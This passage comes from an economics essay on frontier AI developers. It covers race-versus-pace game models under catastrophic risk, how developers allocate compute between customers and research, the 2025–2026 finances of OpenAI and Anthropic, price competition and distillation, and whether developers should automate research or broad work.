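The result is different if a second party adds no risk by joining in, for instance because self-improvement is either always disastrous or always harmless. Once one party has started, the other faces the same risk whatever it does. It gets 1 − *r* if it joins in and −*r* if it holds back, so joining is better by 1 however large *r* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the timing of deployment, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so it does not deter any player even if it is very large.

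That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because it takes the rival's decision as given. In Conitzer's game with *r* at 1.5, neither party wants to be the first to start, even if the risks are not additive. If each expects the other to hold back, both do, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Reaching that point is difficult when every developer expects the others to continue.

Firms that can see and respond to each other's progress may manage "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk disaster.

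Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the risk compares with the profit from speed. In an illustrative case, the risk is constant once the leader is ahead of safety research. Profits in this case grow 5 percentage points a year faster when both firms race than when both pace, and one firm's profits grow 10 points faster if it races while its rival's speed stays the same. If the risk is below about 5 per cent a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10 per cent, racing indefinitely is no longer an equilibrium.

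These thresholds rise with the commercial return on speed. If a better model brings in much more profit, firms will race despite risks that would have stopped them if the gain were smaller. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, so the thresholds would be lower if firms also cared about harm to others.

The gap between the firms also matters. A leader not far ahead of safety research may pause while its rival catches up, after which both can pace, but a leader far ahead of safety research keeps racing because a long pause would cost too much and would not remove the danger for some time.

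In Fudenberg and Koh's game, knowledge of a rival's progress can make development safer. If a new AI model stays secret for a year before release, a firm can break an agreement to pace and go unnoticed for that year. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, that firm gains a lead equal to six months of work at full speed. In the middle range of risk, firms cannot sustain pacing if the delay is long enough. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result because their teams move only once, so a team that learns it is close to winning can exploit this without facing retaliation. AI developers release models repeatedly, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's game, at least until one has a lead that others cannot overcome.

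Neither model includes AI that speeds up AI research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes it in a model of a race between three developers. The race starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the race as at the start. Each developer's compute also doubles every six months.

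The research loop makes a small lead more valuable as the race goes on. Gan's equations imply that a developer working at the standard pace covers about 4 per cent of the distance in the first three months and about half of it in the last three. A rival three months behind on the same path would have covered only about half the distance when the leader finished.

Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5. In the main scenario, the developers put 50 per cent of their compute into this research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would put in 0.06 per cent and finish in 69 months.

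The gap between 18 and 69 months is not a forecast. Gan assumed the 50 per cent share and then chose how much a head start matters so that the model would produce it. The scenario's 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed is also an assumption, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The more useful results come from changing one thing at a time:

| Change to the race | Share of compute for research | Length of race |
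|---|---|---|
| None (three developers) | 50% | 18 months |
| Two developers | 11% | 28 months |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 15 months |
| Head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months |
| Head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months |

Halving the prize's share of what is at stake has the same effect as halving the importance of a head start, because only the product of the two matters. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, so their releases would have less effect.

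Spending more on safety also makes speed less dangerous, which encourages developers to go faster and offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the developers put the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, leaving nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Neglecting customers doesn't hurt developers in the model, which counts only what they have at the end of the race. A real developer that stopped serving customers would need very patient investors, so competition for a distant prize probably explains less of actual behaviour than it does in this model.

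### If every developer's model is the same

Developers need the prospect of profit to keep racing, and recursive self-improvement might remove it. If AI systems do the research, and every developer has similar chips and data, they may all arrive at equally good software. Customers would then choose on price. Suppose it costs $1 to run a model on some task. A developer that charges $1.50 will lose the work to one that charges $1.40, and competition will continue to push the price down to $1. That price covers chips and electricity but none of the cost of developing the model, so the developers' investors would lose their money, although customers would gain enormously.

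Followers could make this happen sooner. Suppose one company develops three model generations, each of which helps to build the next. A rival that buys access to the third could use it to build a fourth without having paid to develop the first three. The better a model is at AI research, the more it can help a rival that gets hold of it.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that developers' software will converge. Their methods may well become equally good once there is little left to discover, but until then, a few months' lead can mean a much better model, particularly if AI is speeding up research. The argument is stronger as a description of what happens after progress slows than as a reason to expect no profits before then. In the earlier example, even one quarter without competitors was enough to repay the cost.

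Secrecy can protect that lead. A developer can keep its best model for its own staff, limit how much outsiders use it, or hide the reasoning behind the model's answers so that rivals have less to train on. Each of these measures loses the developer some revenue, and theft or a rival's own discovery could still end the lead.

An advantage in computing power is more durable. If one developer can run the same model at a cost of 0.80 while its rivals' cost is 1, it can charge just under 1 and keep almost 0.20 as profit. A developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers, so it may stay ahead even if its rivals have the same software. If chips are scarce, no developer can undercut the others for long, because none has enough chips to serve the whole market. But a developer that rents its chips may then pay most of the profit to their owner.

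Customers may also stay with a developer out of habit or because they have built their systems around its models. Their use gives the developer data that rivals lack, including a record of where its models fail. These advantages could last even if rivals had identical models. But an AI good enough to redesign itself could probably help a customer switch to another developer.

A decisive lead would make the usual price competition irrelevant, and some investors may be betting on one. A developer that had far better AI for even a short time might use it to take control of other industries or resources that would keep their value after rivals caught up. Nobody knows how long such a lead would have to last. Without a decisive lead, profits would probably move towards whatever stays scarce, such as chips, private data or established customers. Developers that own little of these would struggle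 to pay for their next model from sales.

### Selling a model or using it

A developer that keeps a model to itself can still use it for its own research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. Gan works out how a regulator should divide such a pool to limit the risk of catastrophe. A standard economic argument can show how a developer would divide it to maximize profit.

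Such a developer should divide its chips so that the last hour of computing it sells adds as much to profit as the last hour it uses for research. Leaving out side effects, the two uses are equally valuable at the margin when:

extra profit from selling the hour = time saved on the next model × profit gained per unit of time by having that model sooner

Suppose a block of chips would earn $30 million from customers in a month. If the developer used it for research instead, the next model would arrive two days sooner, and each of those days would be worth $10 million. Research would then be worth $20 million, so the developer should sell to customers. If better AI researchers doubled the time saved to four days, research would be worth $40 million, and the developer should use the block for research. As it moved more blocks into research, each one would save less time, and the remaining customers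 would be those willing to pay the most. The developer would stop when another block was worth the same in either use.

Competition changes how much a firm gains from having a new model sooner. In the earlier example, a secure monopolist gains 4 from getting its model a quarter sooner, while a firm that would otherwise have no customers gains 14. The threatened firm should therefore value the same research time three and a half times as highly.

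A model of how a developer divides its chips between serving customers and research should count the side effects of sales as well as the revenue. Sales bring in data and win customers who may stay, but they also let rivals study the model or use it in their own research. If a developer cannot raise enough money from investors, a dollar of revenue is worth more than a dollar to it, because it needs the money to buy chips for the next model. A developer that can easily rent more chips faces little trade-off, because it can keep renting them for both uses until the last one is worth only its rent.

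A developer would keep its best model entirely to itself if no customer would pay as much for an hour of computing as that hour is worth to the developer's own research, after accounting for the help a release would give its rivals. This is most likely when the model is very good at AI research, chips are scarce, investors are patient and no rival is about to release something as good. A rival's release would remove much of the benefit of secrecy and start to take customers away.

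Even then, the developer could sell an older or smaller model that needs fewer chips for each answer, or sell limited access to its best model at a very high price. Once its own researchers have a better model, it also loses less by selling the previous one. Commercial incentives are therefore more likely to delay a release than to prevent it for good. A longer delay would give the developer a bigger head start in research and, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, make it harder for rivals to trust a promise to slow down.

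Outsiders cannot easily tell how close developers are to this balance. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on something other than paying customers. That share is consistent with a high value on research, but it is an average, while the condition concerns the last hour of computing. It also does not separate experiments from AI systems working as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much inference compute developers use for research and found none.

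## What company accounts and prices show about the return on a new model

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported large losses, but their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, suggest that the underlying business is sound. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) summarises their argument that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that the company loses money only because it is already spending more on the next one.

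Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model one year and earns $2 billion from it the next, after paying to serve customers. If it also spends $4 billion on a successor in the second year, it reports a loss of $2 billion, even though the first model earned twice what it cost. The losses would end if spending stopped growing. If salaries are ignored, a developer with a gross margin of 50 per cent could then use half its chips to serve customers and half for research, with the profit from the first half paying for the second.

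### Whether GPT-5 earned back its cost

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI tested the claim on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. They estimated its finances from press reports and company statements, then revised the estimates in March 2026 after hearing from people familiar with the matter. They had no separate sales figures for the model, so they counted all of OpenAI's sales while GPT-5 was the flagship.

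| Item | Estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Revenue, August to December | 6 |
| Inference compute | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
| Staff, marketing and office costs, excluding research | 1.7 |
| Research and development, April to August | 5 |

OpenAI's gross margin was about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 25 to 45 per cent. Staff, marketing and office costs used up nearly all of the gross profit, and OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate agreement. Even without those costs, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn back the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before its launch. GPT-5.2 replaced it after four months, and by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it.

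The ten months would fall to about seven with a gross margin at the top of the range and rise to 13 with one at the bottom. How the cost of free users is counted matters more, because serving them took up nearly half of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. If that cost is treated as an investment in future customers, as marketing might be, gross profit roughly doubles and the ten months fall to about five. But OpenAI still has to recover that investment from later subscriptions or ad revenue.

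The $5 billion figure is also fairly arbitrary. Sevilla and colleagues started counting after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, in April, but GPT-5 relied on methods developed for o1 and o3. Some of the spending went on experiments that failed, and some will help with GPT-6. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a small part of research compute. Most research spending therefore does not belong to any one model.

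Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough figures to illustrate how much an earlier discovery can be worth. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training) and then teach it particular skills (post-training). With post-training spending held at $2 million, new methods could cut the pre-training spending needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million. The accounting is difficult because GPT-5 looks more expensive if its cost includes a share of what was spent discovering those methods, rather than all of that spending being assigned to earlier models.

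Comparing whole years avoids this problem. According to the figures Sevilla and colleagues use, OpenAI took in about $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $8.8 billion on inference. That left $4.3 billion, while research and development cost $15 billion.

But much of the research done in one year pays off in the next. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. If revenue for the whole of 2026 is three times that of 2025 and the gross margin stays the same, gross profit will be about $13 billion, slightly less than the cost of the previous year's research. If revenue only doubles, gross profit will be less than $9 billion. Altman and Amodei's claim therefore depends heavily on continued growth.

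A model that never earns back its cost can still be worth building. It can attract investors, and some of the research carries over to its successor. Without it, the developer might also lose existing customers, as the models of competition predict.

That threat seems to have influenced the design of GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but only with more time and experimental compute than it could spare. Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. Competition probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5 sooner instead of doing a larger training run.

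### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published much more detailed figures in October 2026, in the prospectus it filed to sell shares to the public. US law makes companies liable for false statements in a prospectus, so its figures are better evidence than the press reports behind the GPT-5 estimates. Anthropic added its third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarised them in Fortune. The table also uses figures from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and loss are the nine-month totals minus the figures for the second and third quarters.

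| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

In the first quarter of 2025, each dollar spent on compute brought in only about 40 cents. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, and without them it would have made an operating profit. Its net loss for that quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of this came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which has little to do with the cost of building or running models.

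Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of it went on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. That is more than the entire compute bill, so it probably covers all research spending, including salaries.

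On that reading, Anthropic did better in early 2026 than Amodei's claim requires. Its first-half revenue was $16.3 billion, and it had almost $14 billion left after the cost of serving customers. That was enough to pay for all its research on future models, though other expenses left it with a small operating loss. In 2025, OpenAI's gross profit covered less than a third of its research costs.

However, the two companies' margins are not directly comparable. When a customer buys access through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the share it receives, as You and Bye explain. Anthropic then pays the platform its share, and the $2.4 billion may not include all of that payment.

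### How closely compute follows revenue

The growth models' assumption that compute spending rises one for one with revenue did not hold for Anthropic in the short run. Its revenue grew almost 15-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its compute costs grew fourfold, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing (Parekh, 2026). In the next quarter, revenue grew by 47 per cent and compute costs by more than 75 per cent.

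The likely reason is that data centres take longer to build than customers take to sign up. When demand jumped, Anthropic had to buy extra compute at short notice, at a price it describes as significantly higher than under its long-term contracts. This short-term compute cost about $5 billion in the third quarter, half the total, and was the main reason revenue per dollar of compute fell. Money from a successful model therefore bought less compute than it would have with more time to plan.

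According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI over several years. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026. Higher revenue can help pay for this growth, but Anthropic was already increasing its compute spending when its sales covered only a fraction of the cost.

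Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is far more than its current sales could pay for. About half of this is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026. Paying that $69.8 billion would take roughly a full year of revenue at its third-quarter level.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines seven contracts worth $630 billion and reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Yicai, reports that about $214 billion of the total covers agreements that one side can still end before they take effect, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier raising money or getting a site ready. If suppliers don't meet these conditions, Anthropic may owe less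 but also get less compute.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and at the end of September they had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at the coming year's rate. It could therefore survive a bad year, but not a long period without revenue growth while its commitments came due.

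A fall in sales would not slow Anthropic's research until the company had to sign new contracts or raise money. Anthropic would still have to pay for many of the chips that had served the lost customers, and it could use those chips for research at little extra cost.

### How long a model keeps earning

Developers have little time to earn back the cost of a model. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, and concludes that new models seem to be the key to renewed growth.

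The 80 per cent figure alone does not show that new models increase total sales. If every customer moved to the newest model on its release day, new models would bring in all the revenue even if total sales never grew. The figure does show how quickly customers replace old models, so a model that needed ten months to earn back its cost, as GPT-5 did, would have to earn back most of it in the first six.

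Customers can also move to a rival. Ramp handles payments for more than 85,000 US businesses and publishes data on their AI spending. In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of them paid for AI, 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). At least 28.5 per cent therefore paid both, or about half of those that paid for AI. These businesses can move work from one developer to the other without signing up with a new supplier. Ramp's customers tend to be start-ups and technology companies, though, so other businesses may be slower to switch.

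Anthropic's existing customers, by contrast, were spending about nine times as much on average as the same customers had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months but predicts that switching costs will last longer, because large customers build Anthropic's products into their own systems.

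Both can be true, since a business can spend far more with Anthropic while giving OpenAI the tasks that OpenAI's latest model does better. Sacra describes companies doing this after new releases. The retention figure also comes from a year in which demand grew very quickly, so it is weak evidence of how loyal customers would be in a slower market.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shorten the time a developer has to earn from a lead. Since January 2026, the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for the same length of time. An open-weight model of similar quality could therefore appear well before a closed model had earned back its cost, and anyone with enough chips could offer it for only what it cost to run.

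So far, this has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from growing. Chinese developers make some of the strongest open-weight models, but Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That comparison leaves out some of the competition from open-weight models, because a business can run one without paying its developer. The programming company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so it does not have to buy everything from Anthropic.

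Rivals can also use distillation to shorten the period in which a model earns money. They send the stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. If the answers include the steps of a solution, their model can learn those too.

Buying a model's answers to train a copy costs a rival far less than the research behind the model. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, so ten billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000 at the list price, plus the cost of the questions. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the research behind GPT-5 cost $5 billion, 10,000 times as much. The rival still needs a capable model to start from and enough compute to train it, and its copy may do badly on tasks that the answers did not cover. But it can skip many of the experiments that the first developer paid for.

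A developer can block customers it suspects of distillation, but it then loses their revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion. This covers violations of every kind, and the part due to distillation could be small. If a distilled model takes away many other customers, though, the developer loses far more than it earned by selling to the distiller.

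### Falling prices and growing demand

Even without copying, competition and technical progress quickly reduce the price of any given capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it halves roughly every three months. In the ten months that GPT-5 would have needed to earn back its cost, the price of the same performance would fall to about an eighth of the original.

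The developer's costs also fall, so its profit on each task can shrink more slowly than the price. But a developer that kept selling the same capability at the market price would need usage to grow 13-fold every year to keep its revenue constant. It could instead sell a better model at a higher price. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, its model for demanding, long-running projects. Some of the difference may reflect higher running costs, but customers would not pay five times as much for Fable unless it did some things better than Sonnet. Falling prices therefore reduce what each model earns and give developers a reason to replace it sooner.

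Price cuts can raise revenue if customers respond by using AI much more. A task costs about 40 per cent less on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, so Anthropic would earn more from a customer that switched only if the customer increased the number of tasks it ran by more than two-thirds.

The heaviest users came close to this point in the summer of 2026. Ramp found that the top 1 per cent of businesses by AI spending paid a median of $9,873 per employee in July and $9,568 in September, about 3 per cent less. If they had used only Opus and received the full price cut, they would have got about 60 per cent more work for slightly less money. But they used many models, and Ramp warns that its estimates for such a small group are volatile. Their decisions still matter because 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers spend with OpenAI and Anthropic.

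Ramp's lead economist attributes the slowdown in their spending mainly to falling prices. Anthropic's accounts suggest that prices explain only part of its slowdown. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, $1.4 billion less than the increase in the second. Anthropic estimates that price reductions and contractual discounts cost it about $600 million, or roughly two-fifths of that difference. If customers had used the models just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47 per cent, still far below the previous quarter's 144 per cent. This calculation may overstate the effect of lower prices, since customers would have used the models less at the old prices.

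SaaStr also considered whether summer holidays explained the difference. An August lull would have had to be about two and a half times as large as the Christmas dip in AI spending to account for all of it. Holidays may have contributed, but they probably don't explain the whole difference.

Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the industry's capacity to produce them. This shortage limits price competition. If capacity catches up, prices may fall faster, and the profits of early 2026 would be a poor guide to what later models will earn.

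Online experiments cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that customers keep a large part of the benefit. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts in the third quarter saved its customers up to about $600 million on work they would have bought anyway. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

Developers could capture more of this benefit without building a better model. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that advertisements in ChatGPT might bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year, even with no new users. Advertising could strengthen the revenue loop, but it might also reduce the pressure to improve the model, because people who use a free product for simple questions may not notice an improvement.

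### Sales without the new model

To calculate the return on a new model, a developer needs to know what it would have earned without it. Suppose quarterly revenue rises from 10 to 14 after a launch. If more businesses had been about to adopt the old model anyway, revenue might have reached 12 without the launch, so the new model added only 2. If a rival had been about to take half the customers, revenue might have fallen to 5, so the new model added 9. The accounts would show the same increase of 4 in both cases.

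Adoption of existing technology clearly accounts for some of the revenue growth. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while if models stopped improving, as more people learned to use them. They also think better models made a large difference in 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August, and they suggest that AI systems for programming crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

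The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic had been selling its programming product, Claude Code, since February 2025, so a new kind of product cannot fully explain the faster growth a year later. But the company was also signing up large businesses and acquiring more compute, and its accounts do not show how much each factor contributed. You and Bye compare the surge to the one after ChatGPT's launch, after which OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold a year. If revenue depends on such thresholds, one model may earn an enormous return and its successor very little, even if both improve by the same amount on benchmarks.

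Anthropic's weaker third quarter is some evidence that a company does worse commercially when its models fall behind its rivals'. Mowshowitz attributes the weakness partly to a relative decline in the models' practical quality, since users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Among Ramp's businesses, the share paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points in September, while the share paying Anthropic rose by 0.25. These figures fit that explanation, though the price cuts came at the same time.

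A developer could get better evidence by giving a new model to a random half of its customers a few weeks before the rest and comparing what the two groups spend. This would roughly measure how revenue responds to capability, which is an input to the growth models. It would miss the customers that the new model attracts from rivals or keeps from leaving later.

### What investors expect

Revenue also affects a developer's budget through investors. According to Parekh, investors and lenders supplied Anthropic with $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 28 times the cash its operations brought in. Anthropic kept most of this money, so investors did not directly pay for much of that year's research. But cash reserves make it easier for a company to persuade suppliers to build data centres that it cannot yet afford from sales.

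Some suppliers are also investors. Google owns part of Anthropic and has agreed to provide at least $121 billion of hosting, so it can gain from its investment both as a shareholder and as a seller of compute. The largest cloud companies may also need outside money. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that cash spending on equipment and buildings at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In a separate study in August, Epoch AI judged that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth.

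Investors seem to respond strongly to revenue. Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.5-fold, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, and its quarterly revenue rose by almost the same factor between the first and second quarters. Before the third-quarter results, investors had discussed a value of about $2 trillion for the share sale. 吕 reports that by early November some were considering about $1.5 trillion, although revenue was still rising.

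That $500 billion difference is about 350 times the gap between the second quarter's revenue increase and the smaller one in the third. Slower sales were probably not the only reason for it, because falling technology shares and higher financing costs also contributed.

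## What developers train their models for and where they use them

A developer that can afford a new model still has to decide what to train it to do. Researchers who spend a month training it to process insurance claims can't spend that month training it to run experiments. Economists study such choices as directed technical change. In 1932 John Hicks suggested that high wages lead firms to invent ways of saving labour, and around 2000 Daron Acemoglu built growth models in which firms direct research to wherever it earns the most.

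In Acemoglu's models, an invention earns more if it helps produce something expensive (the price effect) or if more people can use it (the market-size effect). In 2024, the US had about 1.7 million software developers, with median pay of about $133,000, and about 2.8 million customer service representatives, with median pay of about $43,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Multiplying workers by median pay puts the market for programming at roughly $225 billion a year and the market for customer service at roughly $120 billion. A company that could automate a tenth of either job would start with programming, unless customer service were much cheaper to automate.

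Good evidence for the market-size effect comes from medicine. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the US population, which alter demand for particular drugs regardless of what companies invent. They estimated that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs. But patents let a drug company keep a market to itself for years. An AI developer whose rivals catch up within months captures less of any market it opens, so market size should matter less to it.

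An AI developer is also among the users who gain most from its models. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a model that made the same research 1 per cent cheaper would save it nearly $200 million a year. The company would keep that saving, whereas much of the value of a better product goes to customers and rivals.

### Faster research without better products

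Skill at AI research and skill at paid work may not improve together. Cunningham and colleagues model this by distinguishing between narrow and broad capabilities. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capabilities help to find further improvements.

As in the simpler growth model, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if the direct effect of past improvements and the research loop add up to more than one. But now only narrow capabilities count towards the loop, so algorithmic progress could accelerate even as progress on the work that customers pay for slows. Whether that happens depends on how much each further gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities, and whether this effect shrinks as algorithms get better.

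Suppose the direct effect is 0.3 and the narrow loop adds 0.9, for a total of 1.2. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency then rises by about 15 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If the response of broad capabilities falls by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9. Because this is below one, their growth slows by about 7 per cent with each doubling of efficiency.

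A shortage of data could cause such a fall. A program can measure whether a new algorithm runs faster and try again thousands of times, but it can't measure as quickly whether a hospital's new rota works. Cunningham and colleagues find the possibility plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They also say that dividing cleanly between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. Acceleration might extend to everything that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, but not to the rest of the economy.

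Even progress in algorithms might come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of model development more than others. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process uses almost no compute, the run still needs half as much as before, and improving the process further saves very little. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

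Customers have little reason to pay for a better training method unless it gives them a better product. A developer whose models speed up AI research but have few other skills would have to rely on investors, or on customers such as software companies that want those same skills. Developers therefore need to judge which skills customers will pay for.

### Broad automation or AI research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for broad skills in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Epoch AI published in March 2025. Research and development accounts for about 3.5 per cent of US GDP, while workers of all kinds receive more than half of GDP. The following month, Erdil and Barnett launched Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu. The company's stated aim is to automate the whole economy, and its founders put the potential market at the $18 trillion a year that US workers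 earn, or about $60 trillion worldwide. A developer that captured 1 per cent of the US figure would take in $180 billion a year, more than two and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

There is also a technical argument for selling AI widely. A researcher has to plan for months, work with colleagues, handle unfamiliar software and notice when a result looks wrong. An AI system that could do all of this could also do many other jobs, so developers would probably automate much other work before they had fully automated research. On this view, developers should sell AI for many kinds of work, collect data from that work and spend the revenue on more chips.

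Others think AI research is the most valuable job to automate because it improves every later product. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional developer focuses on AI systems that can speed up its own research. Research's small share of GDP doesn't weaken the case for this strategy. A leading developer employs only a few thousand people, but one better training method can improve a model for all of its users at once, so the staff's wages are a poor measure of what their discoveries are worth.

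Erdil and Barnett reply that automating research alone would probably not speed up AI progress dramatically, because researchers also need compute for experiments and data from the outside world. The importance of this reply depends on how much of the remaining work AI researchers could speed up.

Suppose a developer is four years away from automating most office work. It could instead spend one year automating its own research, making no direct progress on office work in that time, and then do the rest three times as fast:

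| Part of the remaining work that does not speed up | Time to automate office work |
|---|---|
| None | 2 years 4 months |
| Half | 3 years 8 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 years 4 months |

In the last case, the detour takes more time than it saves. Steps that might not speed up include waiting for data centres, gathering records of how people do their jobs, and persuading businesses to reorganise. Supporters of the research strategy can answer that better algorithms may need less data and fewer chips, which would reduce these delays, though nobody has measured by how much.

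They can also answer the argument about breadth. Anthropic points out that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. AI could do most of this incremental work without good judgement about which problems matter, and without the physical or social skills that many other jobs require. This is a good argument that AI could automate part of the research, but people would still have to set the direction, and the pace of progress would depend increasingly on how fast they could do that.

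So far, results from customers outside programming only modestly support the case for broad automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Erdil and Barnett could take this as a sign that models still lack the skills most jobs need and that developers should train for them. It could equally mean that firms will be slow to use the models.

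A developer can use its models for both research and serving customers, and the two camps disagree partly about which should come first. The money available from customers limits how long a developer can put research first.

### What developers sell and train for

Coding tools have been the most successful AI products for businesses. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in late May 2026, mainly because of business customers and Claude Code. In June PitchBook put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year and Anthropic's share of business spending on AI coding at 54 per cent. Anthropic earns more than $2.5 billion a year from programming, because other companies also pay to use its models in their coding tools.

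Use has grown along with sales. According to Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity by AI coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

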